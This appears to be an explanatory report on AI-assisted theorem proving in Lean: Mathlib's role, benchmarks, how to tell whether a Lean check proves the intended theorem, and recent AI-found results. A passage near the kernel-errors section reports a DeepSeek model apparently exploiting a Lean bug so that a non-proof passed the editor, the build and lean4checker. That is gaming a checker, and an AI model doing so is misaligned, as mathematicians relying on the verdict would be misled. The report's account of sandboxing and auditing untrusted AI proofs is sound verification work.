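All of these experiments test whether a prover can find results in Mathlib. They provide less evidence about how provers perform when Mathlib lacks a result they need, because even the provers without search could import the whole library and cite any lemma they remembered.

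### The same exercises without Mathlib's definitions

*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing AI without Mathlib. (The lead author is Alexander Taylor, not the Mitchell Taylor who autoformalised papers.) It pairs 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I* with equivalents that use Mathlib's definitions. The companion often builds its own versions of basic concepts, such as the natural numbers and limits. People who knew both analysis and Lean checked the pairs and corrected 33 of the translations.

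Specialised provers made 128 attempts at each exercise, and general-purpose models made eight.

| Model | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 49% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 41% | 69% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 37% | 71% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47% | 70% |

On average, the specialised provers' success rate was about 26 percentage points lower on Tao's versions of the exercises than on the Mathlib versions. The gap depended on how much of Mathlib an exercise replaced with Tao's own definitions. When an exercise needed none of these definitions, the provers solved 67% of Tao's versions and 68% of the Mathlib versions. When it needed ten or more, they solved 6% of Tao's versions and 53% of the Mathlib versions.

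Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers have trouble with unfamiliar definitions, but the provers also had fewer lemmas to use in these exercises. One exercise asks for a proof by induction that runs backwards, from n down to 0. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's natural numbers and in none with Tao's. Mathlib has many lemmas about order and addition for its own natural numbers, and the prover would have had to reprove the ones it needed for Tao's. The experiment can't separate the effect of the missing lemmas from that of the unfamiliar definitions.

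Mathlib's definitions weren't always easier to work with. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved the squeeze theorem twice in 128 attempts using Tao's elementary definition of a limit, but never using Mathlib's definition, which is based on filters. Two successes are weak evidence, but they fit the complaint that Mathlib's generality can make simple facts harder to use.

This is good evidence that the models of late 2025 depended heavily on Mathlib, but it probably overstates how much an agent would depend on Mathlib today. Each attempt by a specialised prover started afresh, without the lemmas it had proved in earlier attempts. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem kept every lemma and built on it.

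### Outdated names

A model can also lose access to lemmas that are still in Mathlib. Suppose contributors renamed `left_inv_eq_right_inv`, a lemma about left and right inverses. A model trained before the change would keep using the old name. Once Mathlib dropped that name, Lean would reject any proof that used it, even if the mathematics was correct.

Baanen and colleagues explain that renaming is easier to repair automatically than other changes. According to Lean Pool's figures, one update broke 100 of 143 projects, and the two before it broke 44 of 59 and 58 of 91.

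Many research projects avoid this by staying on one version of Lean and Mathlib, according to *Lean Refactor* (2026), but then they can't use anything added since. Version changes also affect test results. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists renamed definitions and changes in how tactics behave among the problems with Lean test sets, so a low score may partly reflect a version mismatch.

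Search is a partial remedy. *DRIFT* (2025) points out that a model fine-tuned on old code needs expensive retraining, while a search program only needs a new index of the current library. But a search program can have the same weakness if it was trained on Mathlib. In *Learning an Effective Premise Retrieval Model for Efficient Mathematical Formalization* (2025), the hardest test was finding lemmas that had not appeared in training.

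For agents that can read files, outdated lemma names are mostly a nuisance. *AIProver* (2026) includes instructions for agents to search Mathlib's source code when they're unsure of a lemma's exact name. If an agent uses an old name, Lean's error message shows the mistake, and the agent can look up the new name.

### When AI writes the missing groundwork

The strongest evidence against Mathlib's coverage being a hard limit is that agents now fill its gaps. Gao and colleagues, who built a search engine, acknowledge that a strong agent can do without one by proving the lemmas it needs. At a larger scale, Axiom's agents translated the Stacks Project, and Anthropic's agents wrote most of the theory behind Fermat's Last Theorem.

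Mathematicians with ordinary subscriptions report similar experiences on a smaller scale. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 2026), Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor provide a basic set of prompts for formalising any paper that is under 150 pages and self-contained "modulo Mathlib", meaning that it proves everything it uses except what is already in Mathlib. In February and March they needed special workflows to formalise papers, but most of these are no longer necessary. The guide shows what experienced users can do, but it doesn't report a success rate, so it's unclear how often a newcomer would succeed.

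A research paper usually cites theorems from other papers, which in turn cite others. If Mathlib has none of these theorems, the author must either formalise the whole chain or assume the cited results, in which case Lean confirms only that the paper's conclusions follow from them. Adding a theorem to Mathlib shortens the chain for papers that depend on it. The guide suggests that Mathlib now covers enough for many papers, but that its coverage still determines which ones are easy to formalise.

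In the three mathematicians' own field, Muñoz-Lahoz dealt with a larger gap by starting a separate library for Banach lattices, spaces of functions or similar objects that have both a size and an order. According to Mitchell Taylor, AI tools helped Muñoz-Lahoz build the core theory within two months, and others in the field now contribute. The guide treats building a library like this as a different job from checking a single paper.

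For well-resourced users, gaps in Mathlib now mostly make proofs more expensive. The gaps matter more to people with small budgets, and in subjects where few people can judge whether new definitions are right.

### Hiding part of the library

None of these experiments isolates the effect of coverage. AlphaProof did much better in number theory than in combinatorics, and AlphaProof Nexus had most of its successes in areas where Mathlib is mature. But subjects also differ in difficulty and in how much prose about them is in a model's training data. A better test would give one model the same theorems several times, with different parts of Mathlib hidden.

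Researchers could choose a subject such as measure theory and collect a few hundred theorems that people proved after the model's training ended. The model would attempt them under four conditions:

1. It has all of Mathlib.
2. It has the subject's definitions but not its lemmas, so it can still read every statement.
3. It has neither, and must first write the definitions from a description in words.
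4. It has everything in the subject but lacks an equal number of unrelated lemmas, to show whether hiding lemmas does any harm in itself.

To hide a lemma from an AI system, researchers would also have to hide everything that depends on it, since a later theorem may give the same result in one step. They could find the dependent results automatically using the dependency graph. They would also have to stop tactics such as `simp` from using the lemma.

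Memorization is harder to deal with. A model trained on Mathlib may reproduce the hidden proofs from memory, which would make the library look less useful than it is. Researchers could avoid this by choosing a subject that contributors added to Mathlib after the model's training ended, then comparing the model's results using the versions from just before and just after the addition. They would have to correct for any other changes between the two versions.

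They should also repeat the test with increasing amounts of computing. If the model without the lemmas eventually catches up, the gap in Mathlib only increases the computing needed to find proofs. If it levels off at a lower success rate, coverage limits what that model can prove.

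## Does a Lean check show that the intended theorem was proved?

A mathematician who relies on Lean's verdict assumes that Lean has accepted a proof of the right theorem. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard explained on the Xena blog how to test this assumption. The main example was OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers that had none. Before trusting a result because of its Lean code, Buzzard would ask:

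1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it really prove that statement?
4. Does it get past Lean's official kernel only by exploiting a bug?

Buzzard has no reason to think OpenAI's code would fail, but for many of the papers nobody had yet answered all four questions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports the answers for a much smaller collection, the 26 Lean files behind a website that AI models write.

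### Matching the statement to the theorem

Buzzard's faulty statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which overlooks that Lean's natural numbers include 0, amounts to this:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of statements, so the code defines a statement without proving it. It compiles, but a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample, and Lean accepts a short disproof:

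```
example : ¬ FermatsLastTheorem :=
  fun h => h 3 0 0 0 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

Here `h` is a supposed proof of the statement. Applied to 3, 0, 0 and 0, it would show that 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³, which the tactic `norm_num` refutes by arithmetic.

Formalisers call this a misformalisation, a statement or definition that compiles but doesn't mean what its author intended. This one would do little harm, since nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author remembers to exclude 0 but types `<` instead of `>`:

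```
def EasyFermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a < 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

No natural number is less than 0, so the statement is true for a trivial reason and has a one-line proof.

Sometimes the Lean code is correct but proves a different theorem from the paper's main one. By Buzzard's count, 290 of OpenAI's theorems come with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. (The 290 doesn't quite fit the other figure, since 45% of 722 papers would be about 325.) For example, one paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a commutative algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished.

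Statements are harder to check when they use new definitions. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If one definition described the wrong group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, so the Lean statement would be false and could not have a valid proof. But a definition that covered extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

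Even so, reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading a proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends supervising AI in general this way, with a computer checking the argument and a person checking the translation. It also warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

Mathematicians can learn to read Lean much faster than they can write it. Liehr and colleagues used a game to teach their research community to read Lean. A language model wrote two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error.

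AI systems can do some of this reading too. Artificial Wasteland's agents compared the website's claims with the 26 files and corrected thirteen claims that went further than the Lean code. They also found smaller slips, such as pages that mentioned integers when the files covered only natural numbers. Since AI models also wrote the pages, the agents may have missed some of the same things as those models. For Google DeepMind's own collection of AI-formalised papers, *Formal Papers* states that Lean has checked the proofs, but people still need to verify that the statements are faithful, including those of major theorems that the papers cite.

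### The written proof may be different

If the Lean statement is right and the proof is valid, the theorem is true, but the proof in the accompanying paper could still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that people use the word autoformalisation for two tasks. One is to find any Lean proof of a given theorem, with the written proof as a guide. The other, which is much harder, is to translate a whole text faithfully, including its definitions and arguments.

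An AI system that only has to find a proof of a paper's main theorem can depart from the paper's text. Suppose Lemma 3 is false because it lacks a condition. The system can add the condition, adjust the later steps and finish the proof. Lean then accepts the main theorem, but Lemma 3 as stated in the paper is still false.

Bastounis and colleagues report a similar mismatch between the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The theorem doesn't depend on the written version, because Lean checked a complete proof. But anyone who wants to reuse a step from the written version has to check that step separately.

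They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so none can faithfully translate every possible text. This doesn't prevent people from agreeing on what a particular theorem means.

A statement can also fit the official wording of a problem without answering the question people cared about, and a Lean check can't settle whether it answers that question. OpenAI proved that a fluid can blow up when an outside force acts on it. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026), reports that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through "a controversial loophole".

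### Compiling the code

Compiling somebody else's Lean project means running their programs. Tactics can do anything on the user's computer, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, and a malicious one could interfere with later checks. Buzzard therefore put Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can't reach his other files. His machine ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a larger machine.

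Code that compiles under one version of Lean may not compile under the next. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files failed under Lean 4.36.0. The instructions for one named an older version that still worked. The other had been broken since version 4.33.0, and its instructions named no version, so a reader who followed them with the latest Lean would have seen errors. The agents repaired both files without changing any statements, so the failures didn't mean the theorems were wrong.

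### Missing proofs and extra axioms

Code can also compile without proving its main theorem. Here is a small example:

```
theorem shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry
theorem headline : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
#print axioms headline
```

Lean warns that `shortcut` uses `sorry`. But `headline` gets the two blue check marks that the editor normally shows beside a finished proof, because it does follow from `shortcut`. The last line shows that the proof is incomplete, because Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx` and `#print axioms` lists it. The command would also list any axiom the author had added, such as one that assumed the hard part of the proof. Tau Ceti runs this kind of audit automatically before it merges new code.

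The list of axioms a theorem depends on can change even if nobody edits the file. Under Lean 4.36.0, eight of Artificial Wasteland's theorems depended on `Classical.choice`, although the website had said they didn't. Lean's instance search had begun to find a different proof of a routine fact about equality, and that proof used the axiom. `Classical.choice` is one of Lean's three standard axioms, so the theorems were as reliable as before, and the change mattered only because the website had promised to avoid it.

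Some proofs rely on compiled code to do long calculations. This is faster than having the kernel work through each step, but users also have to trust Lean's compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case where the compiled version of a function disagreed with its logical definition, which made it possible to prove anything. Independent checkers can't verify proofs that rely on compiled code, but an axiom audit shows which ones do.

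### Comparator

Lean's developers have a tool called Comparator for code that nobody has reason to trust. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends Comparator for both. To use it, a person writes a challenge file containing only the statement:

```
import Mathlib

theorem flt : FermatLastTheorem := by sorry
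```

`FermatLastTheorem`, without an "s" after "Fermat", is Mathlib's own version of the statement, and it requires a, b and c to be nonzero. The AI system supplies a solution file with a theorem of the same name. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports the finished proof. It then goes through the following steps outside the sandbox, where the solution's code can't interfere:

- It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel again.
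- It confirms that the theorem in the solution is the one in the challenge.
- It rejects any axiom that isn't on a list of permitted axioms.

Comparator's example settings on Reservoir permit the three standard axioms and include an option to check the proof with nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. The solution can be millions of lines long, but a person only has to read the challenge and any unfamiliar definitions it uses. Comparator can't detect whether the challenge is wrong.

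### Errors in the kernel

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

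Both checkers were wrong to accept the disproof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. nanoda did make the missing check, but the old version had an unrelated bug. That bug had already been fixed, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

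Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, was more pessimistic. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he had never heard of an independent checker catching an error that had got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and compared storing whole proofs for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere. Isabelle can do without stored proofs because only a small set of trusted functions, which apply the rules of logic, can create a theorem. Two days later, de Moura reported several cases in which an independent checker had caught such an error. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more errors in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Independent kernels therefore do catch errors, but users have to keep them up to date.

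The Lean FRO has since released the command it had planned for early 2027. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes `lake check`, which rechecks a project in a sandbox. With the `--paranoid` option, it uses four other kernels as well as the official one. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, which makes a memory error less likely to produce a false verdict. Running everything on a second computer would guard against faulty hardware.

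One of the four kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner at the Lean FRO. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, sets exist that behave as the collection describes. Since nothing can satisfy a contradiction, con-leche can't accept one. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

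The proof still requires some trust. It assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program might also have errors, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used another tool to prove that the translation follows the same method. The two versions depend on different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same error. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people turned to con-leche to check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

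Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. But a model can find one without trying to, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts. In May 2025 members of the Lean community discussed a bug that a DeepSeek model had apparently found. According to Jason Rute, the resulting proof passed the editor, the build command and lean4checker, a tool that rechecks stored proofs with the kernel. Lean had never recorded the theorem, so lean4checker had nothing to reject. Rute thought Mathlib's careful human review was the best safeguard.

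De Moura writes that the current method of checking projects with independent kernels doesn't scale to the largest AI-written ones. One repository, for a result called the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. The Lean FRO is working on ways for independent kernels to check a project in stages.

For small projects, kernel errors now seem less of a worry than wrong statements. Artificial Wasteland ran `lake check --paranoid` on its 26 files, and every kernel accepted all of them. The thirteen exaggerated claims were in the website's prose, which kernels do not check.

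### Whether the logic is consistent

A perfect kernel would still be worthless if the logic it implements allowed contradictions. Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, and he begins his assessment of Lean with its logic. In 1901 Bertrand Russell noticed that a set of all sets that don't contain themselves would have to both contain itself and not. Set theorists responded with axioms that don't allow such a set. In type theory, its definition is a syntax error. Hales thinks mathematicians can take some reassurance from Werner's translations between set theory and type theory.

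*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives a more precise comparison of Lean's type theory with standard set theory for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's type theory can prove such a statement exactly when standard set theory can prove it with one extra assumption, that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Many set theorists accept the assumption, but someone who doesn't would have to find out whether a particular Lean proof needs it.

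### A public registry of checked results

Few readers will run all these checks themselves. In August 2026, Tao (2026) announced in *Palomar* a public registry that does much of this checking. The Lean FRO helped set it up with ICARM, a new institute at Carnegie Mellon that Avigad directs. Anyone can submit a fixed version of a Lean project, whether people or AI systems wrote it. The project must include a challenge file, a solution and a plain-language description of the result.

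Palomar first uses Comparator to check that the solution proves the challenge. A language model then checks whether the description matches the formal statement. Tao tested the process with a formal proof of Sendov's conjecture, which concerns the roots of polynomials and their derivatives. He stresses that registration isn't peer review, since nobody has assessed whether the result is new or interesting.

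The language model is the weak point. It checks whether the formal statement matches the description, which Lean can't do, and it may reach different verdicts on the same submission. But Palomar publishes the exact formal statement of each result, so a sceptical reader can compare it with the description without relying on the model.

### Statements that use only Mathlib's terms

Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* lets visitors limit the list to results that use no library except Mathlib, which is useful for someone who wants to check a statement. The Fermat challenge above contains one mathematical term, and its definition in Mathlib is short. But someone checking the classification of finite simple groups has to read thousands of lines, and checking the Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture requires reading even more.

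Buzzard trusts Mathlib's definitions because experts have checked them carefully. Contributors have also tested them by proving lemmas. If the definition of a prime number had been wrong, somebody would probably have noticed while trying to prove that a prime dividing a product divides one of the factors. A definition that an AI system writes for a single theorem has usually had much less testing.

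Readers still have to know Mathlib's conventions. Consider this attempt to state that a function is constant if its derivative is zero everywhere:

```
∀ f : ℝ → ℝ, (∀ x, deriv f x = 0) → ∀ x y, f x = f y
```

The statement "if `deriv f x` is 0 for every x, then f is constant" uses only Mathlib's terms, but it is false. Mathlib sets `deriv f x` to 0 wherever f has no derivative, because Lean's functions need a value for every input. Let f be 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others. Its derivative is 0 everywhere except at x = 0, where f jumps and has no derivative. Mathlib assigns 0 there too, so `deriv f x` is 0 for every x even though f is not constant. A correct statement would also require f to be differentiable.

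Tau Ceti's organisers accept that AI-written definitions are "a priori, untrustworthy". They are developing tools to help people audit long chains of definitions, and hope that trust in the definitions will grow as more theorems build on them. Some theorems would be much better tests than others. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements and is the only simple group of that size. If Lean verified that the group Tau Ceti defines is simple and has 7,920 elements, readers could trust the definition without working through its details. An unexpected new theorem would be a poor test, because a mistake in the definition might have made it provable.

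## What AI has proved that people had not, and what Mathlib contributed

A valid AI proof may only repeat what people already knew. The competition problems AlphaProof solved all had human solutions. During 2026, however, AI systems proved many theorems that nobody had proved before, including the Riemann hypothesis. It is harder to tell how much formal libraries contributed, because AI companies often announce a theorem without explaining whether the model found the proof in ordinary mathematical prose or in Lean. In several cases, the Lean version came afterwards.

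### Nine statements out of 353

Announcements also tend to leave out the failures. In May 2026 Tsoukalas and colleagues avoided this by running AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's system, on a fixed list of problems and reporting the total. The list was all 353 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators that had Lean statements at the time. The system solved nine, including two from 1970, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem. That figure excludes spending on the 344 failures, which the researchers acknowledge was significant.

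Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, later qualified the count. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that the nine solved statements belong to only seven problems, because some problems have several parts or variants with separate Lean statements. The system settled four of the seven outright. A fifth now counts as solved, although it is still open under one reading of the word "density". The remaining two are open, because the system proved only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other.

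Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried the system on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had translated into Lean. As a check on the translation, the system first had to prove that each Lean definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence. It then proved 44 of the conjectures.

In another case the Lean proof clearly came before the prose. The researchers wanted to know how fast an optimisation algorithm approaches its answer. They left the algorithm's step sizes blank in the Lean file, and the system found new step sizes and proved that, with them, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, a faster rate than the previous bound. The researchers then translated the proof out of Lean for a paper.

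### Where the extra machinery paid

In the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly edits a proof in response to error messages from Lean. Several copies can run at once without sharing anything. The full version, which the researchers used on all 353 statements, adds two things.

The first addition is a shared store of unfinished proofs. Each copy of Gemini picks one, works on it and puts the result back. A cheaper Gemini model compares seven unfinished proofs at a time, and the system converts its rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The copies pick highly rated proofs more often, with a bonus for proofs they have rarely tried.

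The other addition is AlphaProof, which Gemini can call to fill a gap. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. The system stores proofs and disproofs, so another copy of Gemini that reaches the same gap gets the answer immediately.

The researchers then ran simpler versions on the nine statements that the full version had solved, and the basic loop solved all nine. They had expected the extra machinery to matter, because simple loops had done poorly on competition problems when they planned the work. The paper's main text compares costs on six of the nine. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of them (numbers 125 and 138), but about half as cost-efficient as the simpler versions on the other four. Adding AlphaProof alone made little difference to the cost on four of the six and saved money on the other two.

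The basic loop might have solved some of the 344 statements that the full version failed to solve, but nobody ran it on them. The experiment therefore shows that the extra components weren't necessary for these nine, but not which version would solve more problems on the same total budget.

### Erdős problem 125 in Lean

Problem 125 was one of the two on which the full version paid off. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, such as 0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and 10. Let B be the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, such as 0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and 17. Add every element of A to every element of B. As N grows, does the share of numbers below N that are such sums stay above some fixed positive level? An equivalent version of the question in Lean, rewritten for readability, is:

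```
def A : Set ℕ := {n | ∀ d ∈ Nat.digits 3 n, d ≤ 1}
def B : Set ℕ := {n | ∀ d ∈ Nat.digits 4 n, d ≤ 1}

theorem target : answer(default) ↔ 0 < (A + B).lowerDensity := by
  sorry
```

Markers in the file show which parts the system may change. It may replace `default` with `True` or `False` and `sorry` with a proof, but it may not change the question.

The answer is `False`. The kind of argument the system found starts from nearly equal powers of 3 and 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest element of A below 243 is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121, and the largest element of B below 256 is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85. Their sum is 206. Any sum that uses a larger element of A or B is at least 243, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. In general, when 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ are both close to N, the largest element of A below 3ᵏ is about N/2 and the largest element of B below 4ᵐ is about N/3, so roughly the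 last sixth of the numbers below N are not sums.

The same gap recurs at larger scales. Every element of A is a small element plus 3ᵏ times another element of A, and B works the same way with 4ᵐ. If 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ are close enough, every sum is close to N·t plus a number below 5N/6, where t is itself one of the sums. So the share of sums below N·M is at most about 5/6 of the share below M. Repeating the step with ever closer matches between powers of 3 and 4 multiplies the share by about 5/6 each time, so it falls towards zero.

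Tsoukalas and colleagues show an example session. Gemini reasoned informally that the answer should be `False` and broke the proof into lemmas. AlphaProof proved the simple bounds on the sizes of the sets but failed on the main lemma. Gemini decided that this lemma contained too much and split it up:

```
exists_k_m_ratio_close           some 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ are as close as the proof needs
gap_at_aligned_scale             the sums leave a gap at that scale
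independent_bases_zero_density   the lower density is zero
```

AlphaProof then proved all of these in under three minutes.

The session log names the lemmas that Gemini invented and not the Mathlib lemmas underneath them. But Mathlib has a suitable lemma for each routine step of the argument above:

```
Nat.ofDigits_digits                   reassembling a number's digits gives the number back
geom_sum_mul                          (1 + x + … + xⁿ⁻¹)(x − 1) = xⁿ − 1
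Real.exists_int_int_abs_mul_sub_le    any real number has a multiple close to an integer
```

The second lemma gives 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = (243 − 1)/2. The third, applied to log 3 / log 4, gives whole numbers k and m for which k log 3 is close to m log 4, so that 3ᵏ is close to 4ᵐ. Mathlib also supplies the definitions of digits and set addition used in the statement. Gemini came up with the plan of comparing nearly equal powers, working it out in ordinary language before editing the file. So some of the discovery can happen in prose even when an AI system finds a proof in Lean.

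### Formal Conjectures

The Lean statements of Erdős's problems came from Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection that Google DeepMind maintains. Contributors write open problems in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proof. They often add stronger or weaker variants or split a problem into parts, so the collection has more statements than problems.

A contributor needs only definitions to add a problem, and can take most of them from Mathlib, so the collection favours subjects that Mathlib can already describe. Bloom's website had over 1,200 problems when Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their test, so the 353 statements covered less than a third of it. The rest may have been missing because contributors had not reached them, rather than because Mathlib lacked the definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom later wanted 17 problems that had no statement in the collection, so they had AI write the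 Lean versions and Bloom checked each one.

Public statements also let other people repeat an experiment. Google DeepMind added its 492 OEIS conjectures to the collection, and within three months somebody had tried other models on them.

### General models on the same conjectures

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave general-purpose models a few basic tools: Lean with Mathlib, a text editor, Python and a computer algebra system. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 147 of the 492, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus. GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Each success cost around $10 or less on average, about the same as Google DeepMind's estimate for its own system.

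The comparison isn't entirely fair to AlphaProof Nexus. Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the Gemini model that AlphaProof Nexus used, and models were improving fast. Google DeepMind's researchers also checked by hand that the Lean statements of their 44 successes were faithful. Adamczewski used the statements as they were, so a few of the 147 may be easy only because their Lean statements contain mistakes. Still, these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

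On 100 of the conjectures, chosen at random, Adamczewski also tried giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to consult and, separately, using a more elaborate agent that could delegate work and keep notes. Neither made any difference, but each tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points.

Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references. When a model settles one, mathematicians may never have seriously tried to.

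Adamczewski and Bloom therefore built a harder test from 68 conjectures that Bloom considered both difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. Five models got one attempt each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra raised its total to five, at an overall cost of more than $220,000.

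One of the five was the first problem on Bloom's list, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Powers of 2, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest element is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest element of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest element can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. Bloom then found a more natural way to understand the construction, in terms of lattices.

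Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a model in these tests may find a correct argument but run out of money while proving standard results that Mathlib lacks. The scores may therefore seriously underestimate what the models can prove in prose. Because every model had Mathlib, the tests also can't show how many conjectures the models would have settled without it.

### Proofs that came before their Lean versions

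Other AI systems find proofs in prose from the start. Google DeepMind's Aletheia writes, checks and revises its arguments in ordinary language. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, it solved four open Erdős problems in a study of 700. One was problem 1051, on whether certain infinite sums are irrational. *LeanMarathon* describes the later formalisation of that result in 8,513 lines. Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, had failed to formalise it after tens of hours. In this case, the proof was easier for AI to find in prose than to write in Lean.

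In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro also solved several Erdős problems, and Aristotle formalised the proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* adds that one of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A website's "open" label is therefore only weak evidence that nobody had a proof.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a much more important result than the earlier ones. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and expected the answer to grow only slightly faster than n. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics or method for searching through proofs. This suggests that the model worked out the proof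 in prose.

In July the number theorist Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map whenever its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. The counterexample is an explicit formula, so anyone with a computer algebra system can check it, and a formal library adds little.

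OpenAI's next release, on 1 August, settled ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the mathematical arguments, and staff helped to write them up and formalise them in Lean. The arguments seem to have been written in prose first and then formalised.

Anthropic describes the same order of events for a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Claude found the result after someone asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians checked the result, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

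Less is public about how OpenAI's model found its September proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. The company released the proof in both prose and Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result in November.

### OpenAI's October release

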